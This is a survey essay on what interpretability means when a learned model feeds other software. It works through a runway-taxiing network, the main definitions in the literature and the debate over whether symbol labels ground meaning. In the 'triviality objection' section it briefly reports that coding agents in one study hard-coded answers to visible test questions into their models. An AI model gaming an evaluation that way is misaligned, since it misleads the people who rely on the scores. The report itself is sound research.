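# Interpretability requirements for learned models used as modules in larger systems

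## Learned models as parts of larger systems

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples. A programmer chooses its general form, such as a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions with simple non-linear steps in between. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers in that chain, called parameters, until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rule the model follows, and if the network has millions of parameters, the rule is hard to work out from them.

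Learned models usually work as parts of larger systems. A network that reads camera pictures passes its estimates to a steering program, and a language model fills in the fields of a database query. Research on interpretability, the study of how to make learned models understandable, has mostly focused on what a person needs from a model. But a steering program needs a number in known units, with a known error, every time it queries the network, and it can't use a heat map laid over the picture. This raises a separate design question about what a model must provide to the other parts of a system and which kinds of model can provide it.

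### Modules, interfaces and stated meanings

A module, or component, is a part of a system that other parts use through its inputs and outputs. The classic account of how to choose modules is Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). His example is a small program that takes lines of text, forms every rotation of the words in each line, and sorts the results alphabetically. He divides it into modules in two ways. In the first version, each processing step is a module, and most of the steps read the same table in memory, where characters are packed four to a machine word. Changing the packing requires changing every module. In the second version, a single module stores the text and provides functions such as CHAR(r,w,c), which returns the c-th character of the w-th word in line r. No other module accesses the table, so changing the packing requires changing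 only that module. Parnas called this principle information hiding.

A programmer can use CHAR without knowing how it works inside because one sentence can describe its interface, the agreed form and meaning of what passes between two modules. CHAR takes three whole numbers and returns one character, and everyone knows which character those numbers specify.

A learned module usually has a defined input and output format but no specification of which outputs are correct. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, compare a tax program with an image captioner, each built from three components. In the tax program, one component computes income, the next computes deductions and the last writes the return. Each output is right or wrong for the input it received, so an engineer can trace a bad return to one component and fix it. The captioner consists of a detector that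 lists objects with confidence scores, a language model that turns the list into 500 candidate sentences, and a ranker that picks one of them. For one photograph it produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had listed, with low confidence, a blender that was not there, the language model had rated an odd sentence as plausible, and the ranker had chosen that sentence. No rule determines which of them failed. Kästner and colleagues also cite a case from a 2017 study by Nushi and colleagues in which correcting the detector's output by hand made the final caption worse.

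This gap follows from the reason for using learning. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues point out that engineers use it in exactly those cases where they cannot express the desired behaviour in software logic without outside data. If someone could define a blender in terms of pixels, there would be little need to train a detector. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) adds that learned models also lack preconditions, which state what inputs a model is fit to receive. Their outputs often pass between programs as bare floating-point numbers, which Sculley and colleagues list as a warning sign. In a sound design, the output would also carry information about the model that produced it and how to consume it.

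Ordinary software and learned models differ by degree in how fully they can be specified. Kästner and colleagues concede that working programmers almost never see the formal specifications found in textbooks, and that much ordinary software has patchy documentation or none. They argue that someone could in principle write the missing specification for a tax program on demand. But two human judges may disagree about a single caption, and even a very good captioning model will get some captions wrong.

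Engineers use the word "specification" for statements about both parts and whole systems. In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) distinguish between describing what a task should accomplish and describing how to check a proposed solution. "Solve x³ − x = 0" does both, since anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation, but a request to a chatbot often does neither. Verification requires a narrower sense of the word, in which a specification is a precise statement of what the whole system must or must not do. A contract is a promise about one module's outputs, given assumptions about its inputs.

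### Four roles for a learned module

The most familiar role is perception. A learned model reduces raw sensor data to a few quantities, and a controller, a program that turns measured quantities into commands many times a minute or a second, acts on them. The controller's design may be decades older than the network, and it uses the network's output like any other instrument reading. Its designers assumed an instrument with known errors, but no manufacturer's data sheet gives a perception network's error under low sun or on wet ground. A vehicle can contain many such models. The diagram of Baidu's self-driving system Apollo that Kästner and colleagues reproduce has 18.

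A world model predicts how a situation will change, given the actions taken in it. A planner uses it to try out actions without performing them. The planner feeds in the present situation and a candidate action, then feeds the predicted next situation back in with a further action, and repeats this for as many steps as it looks ahead. It then picks the sequence with the best predicted result. One decision may take thousands of calls to the model, most of them about situations that will never occur, and an error at the first step becomes part of the input at the second. Because the planner looks for the highest predicted score, it will also tend to pick sequences whose results the model overestimates.

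In the third role, a classifier, a model that assigns inputs to named categories, supplies symbols to a logic program, which derives conclusions from facts and rules. Suppose a rule states that a vehicle must stop if a pedestrian is on the crossing. The classifier processes the picture and either outputs "pedestrian on crossing" or does not. The logic program receives only this output, not the picture, so if the classifier labels a poster on a bus shelter as a pedestrian, every later step is valid but the conclusion is wrong. Ordinary logical rules also treat facts as either true or false, so they cannot use a confidence score such as 0.84.

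In the newest role, other software calls a language model. *LIDL* (2026), a study of defects in such programs, describes three common arrangements: a direct call to the model, a call that first retrieves documents for the model to use, and an agent that plans several steps and runs tools. In all three, ordinary code may have to read text that a model wrote. According to *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025), when that code needs typed fields but receives free prose, fields go missing or change name, types fail to match, and a truncated answer is treated as complete. The usual remedy is a schema that lists the permitted fields and their types, most often for JSON, a plain text format of named values. *Less Is More* (2026) reports that the major providers now offer schema-constrained JSON as a standard feature.

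A schema fixes the form of a model's answer but leaves most of the meaning open. Stoica and colleagues observed this in 2024, when structured output was a new feature, and later work supports it. *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026) treats correct structure as a precondition for using an answer, not as evidence that the content is right. It cites a 2025 result by Iwanowski and Gahbler, who found that forcing structured output on a model that locates objects in images can lead it to output nonexistent objects in valid form. This is arguably worse for the downstream program than a malformed answer, because a parser can catch a missing bracket but can't detect that an object doesn't exist.

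### A running example: an aircraft on a runway

A small system that automatically steers an aircraft along a runway illustrates most of these issues. A camera looks ahead, a neural network estimates the aircraft's position from each picture, and a controller steers by the estimate. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, describe the best-known version, TaxiNet, which Boeing developed for a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The camera sits on the right wing. The network outputs the cross-track error, which is the sideways distance from the centre line, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the line. A hand-written controller turns these two numbers into a steering angle.

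*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives a version simple enough to work through. A Cessna 208B taxis at 5 metres per second in a flight simulator. With p for the cross-track position, θ for the heading error and φ for the steering angle, the controller is a single line:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

If the network outputs p = 2 and θ = 0, then φ = −1.48, and the minus sign turns the aircraft back toward the line. If it outputs p = 0 for the same picture, φ is zero and the aircraft rolls on two metres off centre. The motion of the aircraft takes two more lines, where v is the speed, Δt the time step and L the distance between front and rear wheels:

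p ← p + vΔt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

These two lines are a small, hand-written world model that shows how a perception error becomes a physical one. If the aircraft starts on the line with a true heading error of 10 degrees and the network keeps outputting zero for both quantities, the controller never steers, and the aircraft drifts sideways at 5 × sin 10°, or about 0.87 metres per second.

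Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line, a limit that the drifting aircraft would pass in under two seconds. Fremont and colleagues wrote this as "always, cross-track error at most 1.5" in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds over time. For runs that begin up to 8 metres off the line, they used a weaker form, which requires the aircraft to come inside the limit within 10 seconds and then stay there. Both are specifications of the whole system. They constrain the aircraft's path and contain nothing about pictures, which are the network's only input. No one has a formula for which arrays of pixels show a runway from two metres left of centre.

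Because the two numbers passed from the network to the controller have an agreed meaning, Fremont and colleagues could rerun the failed simulations with the true values in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, which showed that the network, not the controller, had caused the failures. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a version of the system that doesn't allow this test. Its network is very small, with three hidden layers and 32 hidden units in total, and takes images shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels. Because the network's last layer and the control law are both linear, the paper combines them, so the resulting network maps images directly to rudder commands. The steering is unchanged, but the network no longer outputs a position estimate that other programs could read, check or replace with the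 true value.

The rest of the design varies between papers. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) uses a network with around 100 layers and more than two million parameters. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) divides the distance into five bands and the heading into three, so the rest of the system has to handle 15 possible situations instead of a continuous range.

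### What interpretability has usually meant

Most of the vocabulary for discussing such networks comes from a debate about how people understand models. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers repeatedly called models interpretable without defining the term, and he separated its meanings into two families. Transparency is some understanding of how a model works. Post-hoc explanation draws useful information out of a model after training, but may not reveal how it works.

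Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, such as a decision tree node that represents "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example a proof that training will converge to a unique solution, which exists for linear models but not for deep networks.

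A model can be simple enough to simulate by hand even when its parts are hard to interpret. The 32-unit runway network needs fewer than 4,000 multiplications per picture, so a person with a calculator could simulate it in a day or two. They would get the right steering command but have very little idea of what any unit in the middle stands for. Lipton points out that even models usually considered interpretable, such as a linear model with thousands of inputs or a very deep decision tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also warns that readable parts can mislead. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or infancy.

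Post-hoc explanations include sentences in plain language, pictures of what a network has learned, similar past cases, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. Lipton notes that humans are interpretable only through explanations of this kind. Post-hoc interpretability is also the kind most open to abuse, because a method tuned to satisfy an audience may produce plausible falsehoods. He demanded that anyone who claims a model is interpretable state which definition they are using. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by his three levels of transparency and calls interpretability ill-defined.

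In *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define a system as interpretable to the extent that it can explain its workings in terms a person understands. They distinguish three kinds of evaluation by how close each comes to real use. Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users on their real task, for example by measuring whether doctors catch more errors when they use it to make diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay subjects and simplified tasks. In forward simulation, for instance, a subject sees an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output. For the runway network, the subject would look at a picture and predict the network's estimate, whether or not that estimate is correct. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no subjects and scores a formal stand-in for interpretability, such as the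 depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the stand-in tracks understanding.

"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" argues that people need explanations when part of a system's goal, such as fairness or safety in every situation, has not been stated formally, so a person has to look and judge. Quantified uncertainty does not create this need, since a program can reason about an error bar. The paper says that some systems need no explanation, such as postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, which compute their output without human intervention. Either their mistakes have minor consequences, or long testing has given people reason to trust them. This argument is reasonable for explanations given to people, but it does not address what the sorting machine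 requires from the model that reads the digits.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that designers should build models a person can read instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. A post-hoc explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. She argues that it cannot match the original everywhere, because then it could replace the black box. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the user does not know which. Even an explanation that closely matches a model's predictions may use different features. For example, an explanation of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record may refer to race, which correlates with both, although the model never uses it. Rudin denies that using readable models generally reduces accuracy. Her main example is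 COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use and that takes more than 130 factors. She reports that a list of three rules based on age and past offences predicts rearrest equally well.

That evidence comes from tables with meaningful columns. Rudin grants that deep networks brought major gains on images and that interpretability is much harder to define for image data, but she maintains that designers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. The runway camera is one of these harder cases. Lipton cautions that giving up predictive power for transparency needs a justification in each case, and that applies to the camera too.

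In all three accounts, the reader is human. Lipton's "reasonable time" means reasonable for a person, Doshi-Velez and Kim include the human in their definition, and Rudin favours sparse models partly because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. But Rudin also counts a model as interpretable if its form obeys known structure of the domain, such as monotonicity, where the output never falls as a given input rises. A program can use that property without a person involved. If a credit score never falls as income rises, a program can find the minimum score over a range of incomes, with other inputs held fixed, by evaluating the model once at the lowest income.

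## Interpretable to a person and interpretable to a system

The program that looks up a minimum credit score can use the model without understanding credit, but an applicant whom the bank has refused needs a reason, preferably one she can act on. Several researchers have concluded that a description of a model as "interpretable" is incomplete unless it says to whom, and some of their definitions allow the interpreter to be a machine.

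### Interpretability relative to an audience

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) defines interpretability as the degree to which an agent gains, and can use, the information that a machine learning system provides about itself. The paper distinguishes six roles, several of which one person may hold. Creators build or own the system, operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions based on those outputs. Decision-subjects are the people whom the decisions affect, data-subjects are the people whose personal data was used for training, and examiners audit or investigate the system.

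When a bank uses a model to score loan applications, people in different roles need different explanations. Developers want to find errors and make the scores more accurate. An applicant wants to know what she could change to get a better score, but the bank may prefer not to tell her because applicants could use the information to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. An auditor investigating a past refusal needs the explanation the system gave at the time, which is hard to reproduce if the model has kept learning since. People whose records were used to train the model never see its outputs, so explanations of individual decisions don't help them.

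Tomsett and colleagues expected people to fill most of the roles, with machines taking over more of them in time. In their first example, a website is already both operator and executor. When someone opens a page, the site sends data about the visitor to advertisers' models, collects the bids and shows the highest bidder's advert. Its software needs bids it can compare before the page loads, but it doesn't need an explanation of why an advertiser values the visitor.

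*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that is easier to test. A system is interpretable to a user who can interact with it and accurately forecast its outputs. The paper's example is a thermostat that has an eight-position wheel and a display from 0 to 10, but no manual. The user can translate the wheel position first and then reason: position 6 means high heat, and high heat means an uncomfortable night. Or the user can run the thermostat first and then translate the display: position 6 gives a display of 1, which means uncomfortable. The thermostat is interpretable to this user if both routes always give the same answer. Checking every case is rarely possible, because a system with n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ states, which is over a billion for 30 variables.

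Barbiero and colleagues call the second party "human", but the condition would apply to any party with its own variables and its own way of drawing conclusions from them. Capacity would differ, since a machine can handle far more variables at once than the seven or so a person can.

### Two definitions with room for a machine

The best-known definition that explicitly allows a non-human audience comes from Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *TIP*. They start with a target model, which may be a person, a linear formula, a decision tree or something else with a measurable error on a task. A procedure passes information to the target model, often information drawn from a more complex model, and the target model changes as a result. The procedure is δ-interpretable if

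e(M′) ≤ δ · e(M)

where e(M) is the target model's expected error before the procedure and e(M′) is its expected error afterwards. The smaller δ is, the more useful the information was, and a δ above 1 means that the target model got worse. M and M′ must belong to the same hypothesis class, meaning the set of models of one form, such as linear formulas over a given list of inputs. Without this rule, a procedure could "inform" a linear formula by replacing it with a neural network.

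Dhurandhar and colleagues take a numerical example from a 2010 study by Chang and Weiner on predicting patients' medical costs. A linear model with 32 groups of diagnoses had an average error of 103.64% of mean spending. Adding 19 groups, picked by a selection procedure from the 264 in a more complex model, reduced the linear model's error to 95.83%, so δ = 95.83 / 103.64, or about 0.925.

The same formula applies to people. In one study, 47 students had to judge whether a patient had a disease, and guessing would have given an error rate of 50%. Students who received one kind of rule list were wrong 18% of the time (δ = 0.36), and those who received an unordered set of rules were wrong 3% of the time (δ = 0.06).

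One experiment in the paper shows that a model's usefulness to another model depends on how well the two are matched. Dhurandhar and colleagues used five networks of different sizes to help train a very simple classifier of handwritten digits, weighting its training examples by each network's confidence. The most accurate network, with about 1.2 million parameters, reduced the classifier's error by only 2%. A less accurate one with about 50,000 parameters reduced it by 5%. The large network was almost completely confident about nearly 98% of the images, so its scores contained little information about which images were hard.

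The definition has two weaknesses. Adding 19 inputs to a linear model technically changes its hypothesis class, and Dhurandhar and colleagues defend this by arguing that experts can still read the result, which reintroduces human judgement. A value of δ also covers only one task, so a good δ for steering doesn't show whether another program could use the same model to answer a different question.

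Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, define a relation between any two information-processing systems. System B is interpretable by system A on an input x if A also accepts x as an input and

dist(f_A(x), f_B(x)) < ε

so their outputs differ by less than a small tolerance ε. Suppose a runway network estimates 2.0 metres from a picture, a reference system estimates 1.9 from the same picture, and the tolerance is 0.2. The reference system then "understands" the network on that picture, and if this holds for 90 pictures in 100, it does so to degree 0.9. In a stricter version, for systems whose intermediate steps are visible, A must have a step of its own close to each of B's. The relation can hold in one direction only, since A may have further steps that match nothing in B.

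Pan and Zhang wanted a definition of interpretability for human readers, but they concede that nobody can write down its human side. People recognise a handwritten 4 in countless ways, some without noticing any steps. In practice, Pan and Zhang show a user what each unit in the network responds to and ask whether it matches a meaningful concept.

The definition has a different problem for modules, because whether two modules agree doesn't determine whether one can use the other. The runway controller accepts two numbers and never receives a picture, so under the definition the perception network is not interpretable to it, even if the aircraft steers well. Two copies of the same network are perfectly interpretable to each other, although neither can use the other.

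### A working definition

A definition of interpretability for modules should therefore describe what a module's consumer, the person or program using it, can do with it. A module is interpretable to a consumer, for a stated set of operations, if the consumer can carry out each operation on the module or its outputs with the required accuracy and within the time and other resources available. Changing the consumer, the operations, the required accuracy or the available resources can change whether the module counts as interpretable.

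On the runway, the consumer is the controller and the operation is to read the position and heading. If the network's estimate of the position is always e metres too high, the controller stops steering when the estimate is zero, so the aircraft settles e metres to one side of the line. The specification's limit of 1.5 metres therefore rules out any constant error of that size or more, even without allowing for errors that vary. The controller must finish reading the position and heading before the next steering command is due.

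A verifier, a program that proves or disproves that a system meets a specification, needs a bound on the same network's estimate over a whole set of pictures. Running the network on one picture at a time will not produce this bound, because an image of 8 by 16 pixels with 256 shades of grey has about 10³⁰⁸ possible values. A network that is interpretable to the controller can therefore be opaque to the verifier.

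Once someone has filled in the four entries, the word "interpretable" adds little. *EIS II*, an essay written for engineers, draws a similar conclusion about human-facing methods, treating them as interchangeable with any other way of describing, testing or debugging a model. In its parable, one researcher traces an image classifier's racist errors to particular neurons, but an edit based on her theory creates new errors. Another researcher notices that the training data include few black people and has the model retrained on better data, which mostly solves the problem.

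The closest thing to an implementation of the working definition is a test in *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which comes from work on AI agents that analyse data. The researchers print a fitted prediction model as text, give a language model only that text, and ask it 200 questions about the prediction model's behaviour. The questions include predicting the output for a given input, naming the most important input, and finding an input that would produce a given output. The prediction model's score is the share of questions that the language model answers correctly. The paper uses "agentic" to mean that an agent is the reader. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for a conversation in which a language model builds up a picture of its user in order to help that user understand it.

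In one example from Singh and colleagues, the printed model is y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01. The language model passed three of four tests but could not find the input that would produce a required output. To get y = 6 with the other inputs at zero, x₀ must be (6 − 0.01) / 2.98, or about 2.01, which an algebra program would calculate in one step. Singh and colleagues note that a decision tree, which lists its possible outputs, would have suited the language model better. The best form for the printed model depends on whether a language model or an algebra program has to read it.

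Singh and colleagues then had coding agents write new prediction models to raise both the score and the accuracy. TabPFN, a neural network for tables and the most accurate of the existing models, scored 0.17, and ordinary linear regression scored 0.69. A new model called HingeEBM scored 0.71 and was nearly as accurate as TabPFN. When four data-analysis agents received ten of the new models as tools, their marks on a benchmark judged by a language model rose by 8% to 73%. But HingeEBM prints a simplified linear equation and makes its predictions with a more precise one, so the agent reads an approximation. Rudin's complaint about post-hoc explanations therefore applies here too, even though the reader is a machine. Singh and colleagues did not test whether people find the new models readable.

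### Four hard cases

A mathematical proof is not a learned model, but one famous proof clearly shows that a system can read something a person can't. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) settled whether the positive whole numbers can be split into two parts so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The numbers up to 7,824 can be split this way, but adding 7,825 makes it impossible. They wrote the problem as a logical formula with one true-or-false variable per number, divided it into a million cases, and had a solver refute each one. The solver's proof takes up almost 200 terabytes.

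The consumer here is a proof checker, which confirms that each step is valid. For a typical step, it assumes that the new statement is false, follows the forced consequences and confirms that they lead to a contradiction. Checking all the steps took about 16,000 hours of processor time. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) repeated the exercise with a formally verified checker. The proof grew to 389 terabytes in a more detailed format, yet the checker never used more than 67 megabytes of memory. A checker with little memory can handle a very large proof if it only needs to look at a small part of it at a time.

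A person reading such a proof sees what Heule and colleagues call "a giant heap of random information". People can still read the parts around it. The program that turns the problem into a formula is 19 lines long, and a person can check it by hand. This matters because the proof checker cannot verify that the formula expresses the right problem.

The failure at 7,825 also has a short explanation. Every valid split of the numbers up to 7,824 puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one part and 625 and 7,800 in the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², adding 7,825 to either part would complete a Pythagorean triple. A person can follow this argument, but it relies on a computer's result about every valid split. Heule and colleagues leave open whether a human-readable proof exists.

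A heat map over an image is the opposite case. Suppose it marks the runway's centre line as the part of the image that most affects the network's estimate. An engineer can see at a glance that the network probably isn't relying on a shadow or a parked truck. A planner can load the map as a grid of numbers, but it needs a prediction of where the aircraft will be if the aircraft steers left, which can't be calculated from those numbers. A monitor could use the map to raise an alarm whenever most of the weight falls outside the runway, provided that someone supplied the runway's outline and a threshold.

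The third case is a latent vector, a list of numbers inside a network that encodes its input, with no meaning assigned in advance. Suppose engineers train a perception network and a controller together and check only the steering. The network might send the position p and heading error θ, but it might equally well send

z₁ = p + θ and z₂ = p − θ

if the controller has learned φ = −0.59z₁ − 0.15z₂. For p = 2 and θ = 0, both z₁ and z₂ are 2, and φ is −1.48, exactly as with the original formula. The two systems steer identically for every input. A flight recorder that logs z₁ as the position will be right only when the heading error is zero, and another controller designed for p and θ will steer wrongly. Training fixes the combined behaviour of the pair and leaves the code between them open, so a second training run may produce a different code. Real latent vectors have hundreds of numbers or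 more and need not be linear in anything an engineer would recognise.

A short decision tree can be interpretable to both a person and a program. For example, a tree might steer by −1.5 if p is above 1, steer by 1.5 if p is below −1, and otherwise go straight. A person can learn this rule in a few seconds, and a program can check its three outcomes to prove that the steering command never exceeds 1.5 in either direction. The program can also work out how far the aircraft would have to move for the command to change. All this assumes that p is the aircraft's position, which the label alone can't guarantee.

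As the tree grows, it becomes harder for a person to interpret than for a program. A tree 20 levels deep can have about a million outcomes. A program can still go through them all, but a person can at best follow one path. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, point out that an algorithm can extract short rules from such a tree, or compare neighbouring outcomes to find a small change in the input that would alter the result. Either output makes the tree partly readable to people again.

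People can misread even a small decision tree. Sokol and Vogt cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which people who looked at a drawing of a tree tended to name the input tested at the top as the most important, though it may not be. A reader who finds a model easy may still get the operation wrong, which is a failure under the working definition whether the reader is a person or a program.

### The triviality objection

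The latent vector raises a difficulty for the whole idea. The controller trained with it does everything it needs to do, so by the working definition the vector appears to be interpretable to that controller.

1. A module is interpretable to a system if the system can correctly carry out the operations it needs, at an affordable cost.
2. When engineers train two networks together, the second network needs only one operation, which is to turn whatever the first one sends into its own output.
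3. Successful training makes that operation accurate, and running the second network once is cheap.
4. So every successfully trained pair meets the definition, and "interpretable to a system" means nothing more than "works".

The argument applies even within a single network. If any trained network is split between two layers, the first half is interpretable to the second. Earlier definitions have the same problem. Dhurandhar and colleagues include distillation, in which one network trains on another's confidence scores, in their table of interpretable procedures. In the case they list, the second network's error rose by 27%, and they call a teacher whose student gets worse "interpretable but bad".

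*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows a limit of causal abstraction, a method for showing that a network implements a particular algorithm. Researchers look for an alignment map that translates the network's internal state into the algorithm's variables. They then replace part of that state with values from a run on another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm. It also reports maps with 100% accuracy for language models with random parameters, on a task that requires working out who receives something in a sentence. These models had learned nothing, so the accuracy must have come from the maps.

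The same is true of a consumer with an unlimited decoder. It could extract the aircraft's position from the raw picture as well as from the latent vector, which would make the camera as interpretable as any network that processes its images. The resource limit in the first premise therefore has to include the resources used for decoding.

The reply to the original objection rejects the second premise. On this view, a consumer interprets a module only if it can also use the module for operations that their joint training did not cover. The runway system with two meaningful numbers meets this condition, since nobody trained its hand-written controller with the network, and Fremont and colleagues could replace the network's estimates with true values to find out which part was at fault. The version with z₁ and z₂ does not meet it, since a tester who feeds the true values 2 and 0 into its controller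 gets a steering command of −1.18 instead of the correct −1.48.

In a study by Singh and colleagues, coding agents could see 43 of the 200 test questions while they worked. Some of the resulting models did very well on those 43 and much worse on the 157 hidden questions, and inspection showed that many of these models had the answers to the visible questions written into their printed text. Among the models without this gap, scores on the two sets were fairly strongly correlated (r = 0.65). Scores also stayed similar when GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced GPT-4o as the reader, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.85, so the models were not written in a code that only GPT-4o could use.

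Success on operations outside the training is a good test of whether a module is interpretable to its consumer, but a poor definition. Two modules could have identical parameters even if one was trained jointly with the consumer and the other separately. The consumer could do exactly the same things with both, so it would be odd to call only one of them interpretable. Success outside the training is better understood as evidence that the consumer can do a wide range of things with the module.

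It is also unclear how new an operation has to be. Singh and colleagues split their 200 questions at random, so the hidden questions belong to the same six categories as the visible ones. Answering them correctly rules out memorised answers but doesn't show that the reader could handle a seventh category. If engineers add an operation to the training, the module becomes more useful, but the operation no longer counts as new.

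The reply also cannot disqualify a reader for relying on earlier learning, because that would disqualify every human. A language model can read a printed equation because it has trained on a lot of text containing equations, but people have to learn to read decision trees too. Sokol and Vogt observe that accounts of "inherently interpretable" models usually take this expertise for granted. The relevant difference seems to be between a convention that many readers share, such as metres or English, and a private code between two networks, with many gradations in between.

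The hardest question is how much help the consumer may have in decoding. For z₁ and z₂, two pictures with known positions and headings are enough to work out the translation, and the flight recorder can then log the right values. It seems harsh to call a vector uninterpretable when it takes so little to decode. However, Sutter and colleagues show that everything passes the test if the decoder can be arbitrarily powerful, and they found no principled way to trade its complexity against its accuracy. Restricting the decoder to linear translations avoids the problem only by assuming that networks store information linearly, and they cite growing evidence that some information is stored in other ways. The designers of each system therefore have to decide how many labelled examples the consumer may use and how large the decoder may be.

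## Whether a model's symbols mean what their labels say

Everything a program could prove about the short steering tree depended on p being the aircraft's position. A symbol in a model is grounded when it corresponds to the thing in the world it is taken to stand for. Logic programs and causal diagrams look better grounded than neural networks because their parts are labeled with words such as "rain". Whether such labels are evidence of grounding is disputed, and since 2023 researchers have measured how often a system gives the right answers while its named symbols stand for the wrong things.

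### The argument from labels

John Wentworth set out the sceptical case in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong. His example is a diagram in the style of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causal models. In it, the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement and so make it slippery.

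Wentworth's first premise is that the mathematics doesn't depend on the variables' names. If someone replaced "season" and "sprinkler" with random strings, a program using the diagram would compute the same numbers. The same code could also describe something unrelated, such as how sleep quality depends on room temperature and exercise.

Wentworth's second premise is that interpretability consists of the link between a model's internal variables and things outside the model. When researchers find a neuron that responds reliably to trees, they count it as a success because they now know what the neuron stands for. The equivalent task for a causal diagram is to ignore a node's name and work out what the node tracks in the world. Wentworth argues that this is basically the same problem, and that nobody is better at solving it for diagrams. He concludes that causal and logical models are no more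 interpretable than neural networks. He even thinks networks have an advantage, because people aren't tempted to think they know what unlabelled nodes mean.

A model with two nodes is enough to check the first premise. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and the pavement is wet on 90% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. If the pavement is wet, the probability that it rained is

P(rain | wet) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

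With the nodes renamed A and B, P(A | B) is still 0.66. Suppose a garden's irrigation controller skips watering when the probability of rain is above 0.5. It can't use the 0.66 until someone specifies that A = 1 means a rainy day. If the programmer assumes that A = 1 means a dry day, the controller computes 0.34 for rain and waters a garden that is probably already wet. Nobody could find this mistake by studying the three probabilities, but comparing the recorded values of A with a rain gauge's readings would expose it within a few weeks.

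So the first premise is correct, and it matters to programs as well as people. The second premise is more doubtful. A program can calculate P(A | B) exactly from the unnamed model, which is already useful, and a network trained only to output slipperiness may offer no way to do this. Wentworth's definition leaves such operations out. One commenter on the post similarly argued that a programmer can recognise that part of a program computes a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, and replace it with a library call without knowing what the signal represents.

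### Structure and names

Tan Zhi-Xuan, who posts as xuan and researches probabilistic programming (writing statistical models as programs) at MIT, answered Wentworth by separating two properties of such models. A model has structural interpretability if its designers chose building blocks with known meanings, so that whatever the learning procedure assembles from them has a readable form. It has naming interpretability if its variables and functions have informative names. Tan credited other commenters with the distinction and agreed that many methods for learning programs or causal diagrams produce uninformative names.

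Tan's example of structure without names is a 2019 system by Saad and colleagues that learns short programs describing how a quantity varies over time. Its building blocks include repeating patterns, straight-line trends and sudden changes. Other software can inspect a learned program to determine whether the series is likely to be periodic, even if the series is called x₇. For names, Tan pointed to methods that use ordinary language to guide program learning, and to language models that restore readable names to deliberately obscured code. But a restored name is still a guess about meaning, and it can be wrong in the same way as a name a person wrote.

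Some labels have better support than a guess. Another commenter observed that in a conventional system "season" may come from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. An engineer can inspect the wiring and test the sensor. Wentworth replied to this line of argument that variables in large hand-written programs also drift from what they supposedly represent, and that this causes many ordinary bugs. But he granted that the problem is much worse, for a given size, when a machine generates the system. His argument is therefore strongest when comparing a learned diagram with a learned network, and weakest when someone has built the diagram by hand around working sensors.

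Size was another point of disagreement. Steven Byrnes otherwise agreed with the post but thought its title was too strong. He considered a model that solves a task with 5 unlabelled parameters obviously more interpretable than one that needs 5,000, because there is less to identify. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, a person can understand neither model. Replies to Tan raised the same worry about structure. A readable program that draws handwritten letters may be possible, but a learned model of the whole world would need to include everything from the usual colour of tyres to methods for proving theorems, and might be a billion times more complicated. Tan answered with examples of large symbolic models that people already use, including the Unity game engine and RenderMan, Pixar's software for computing how light forms an image. No single person understands all of either.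 However, people wrote both, and Tan conceded that automatic methods were only beginning to produce anything similar.

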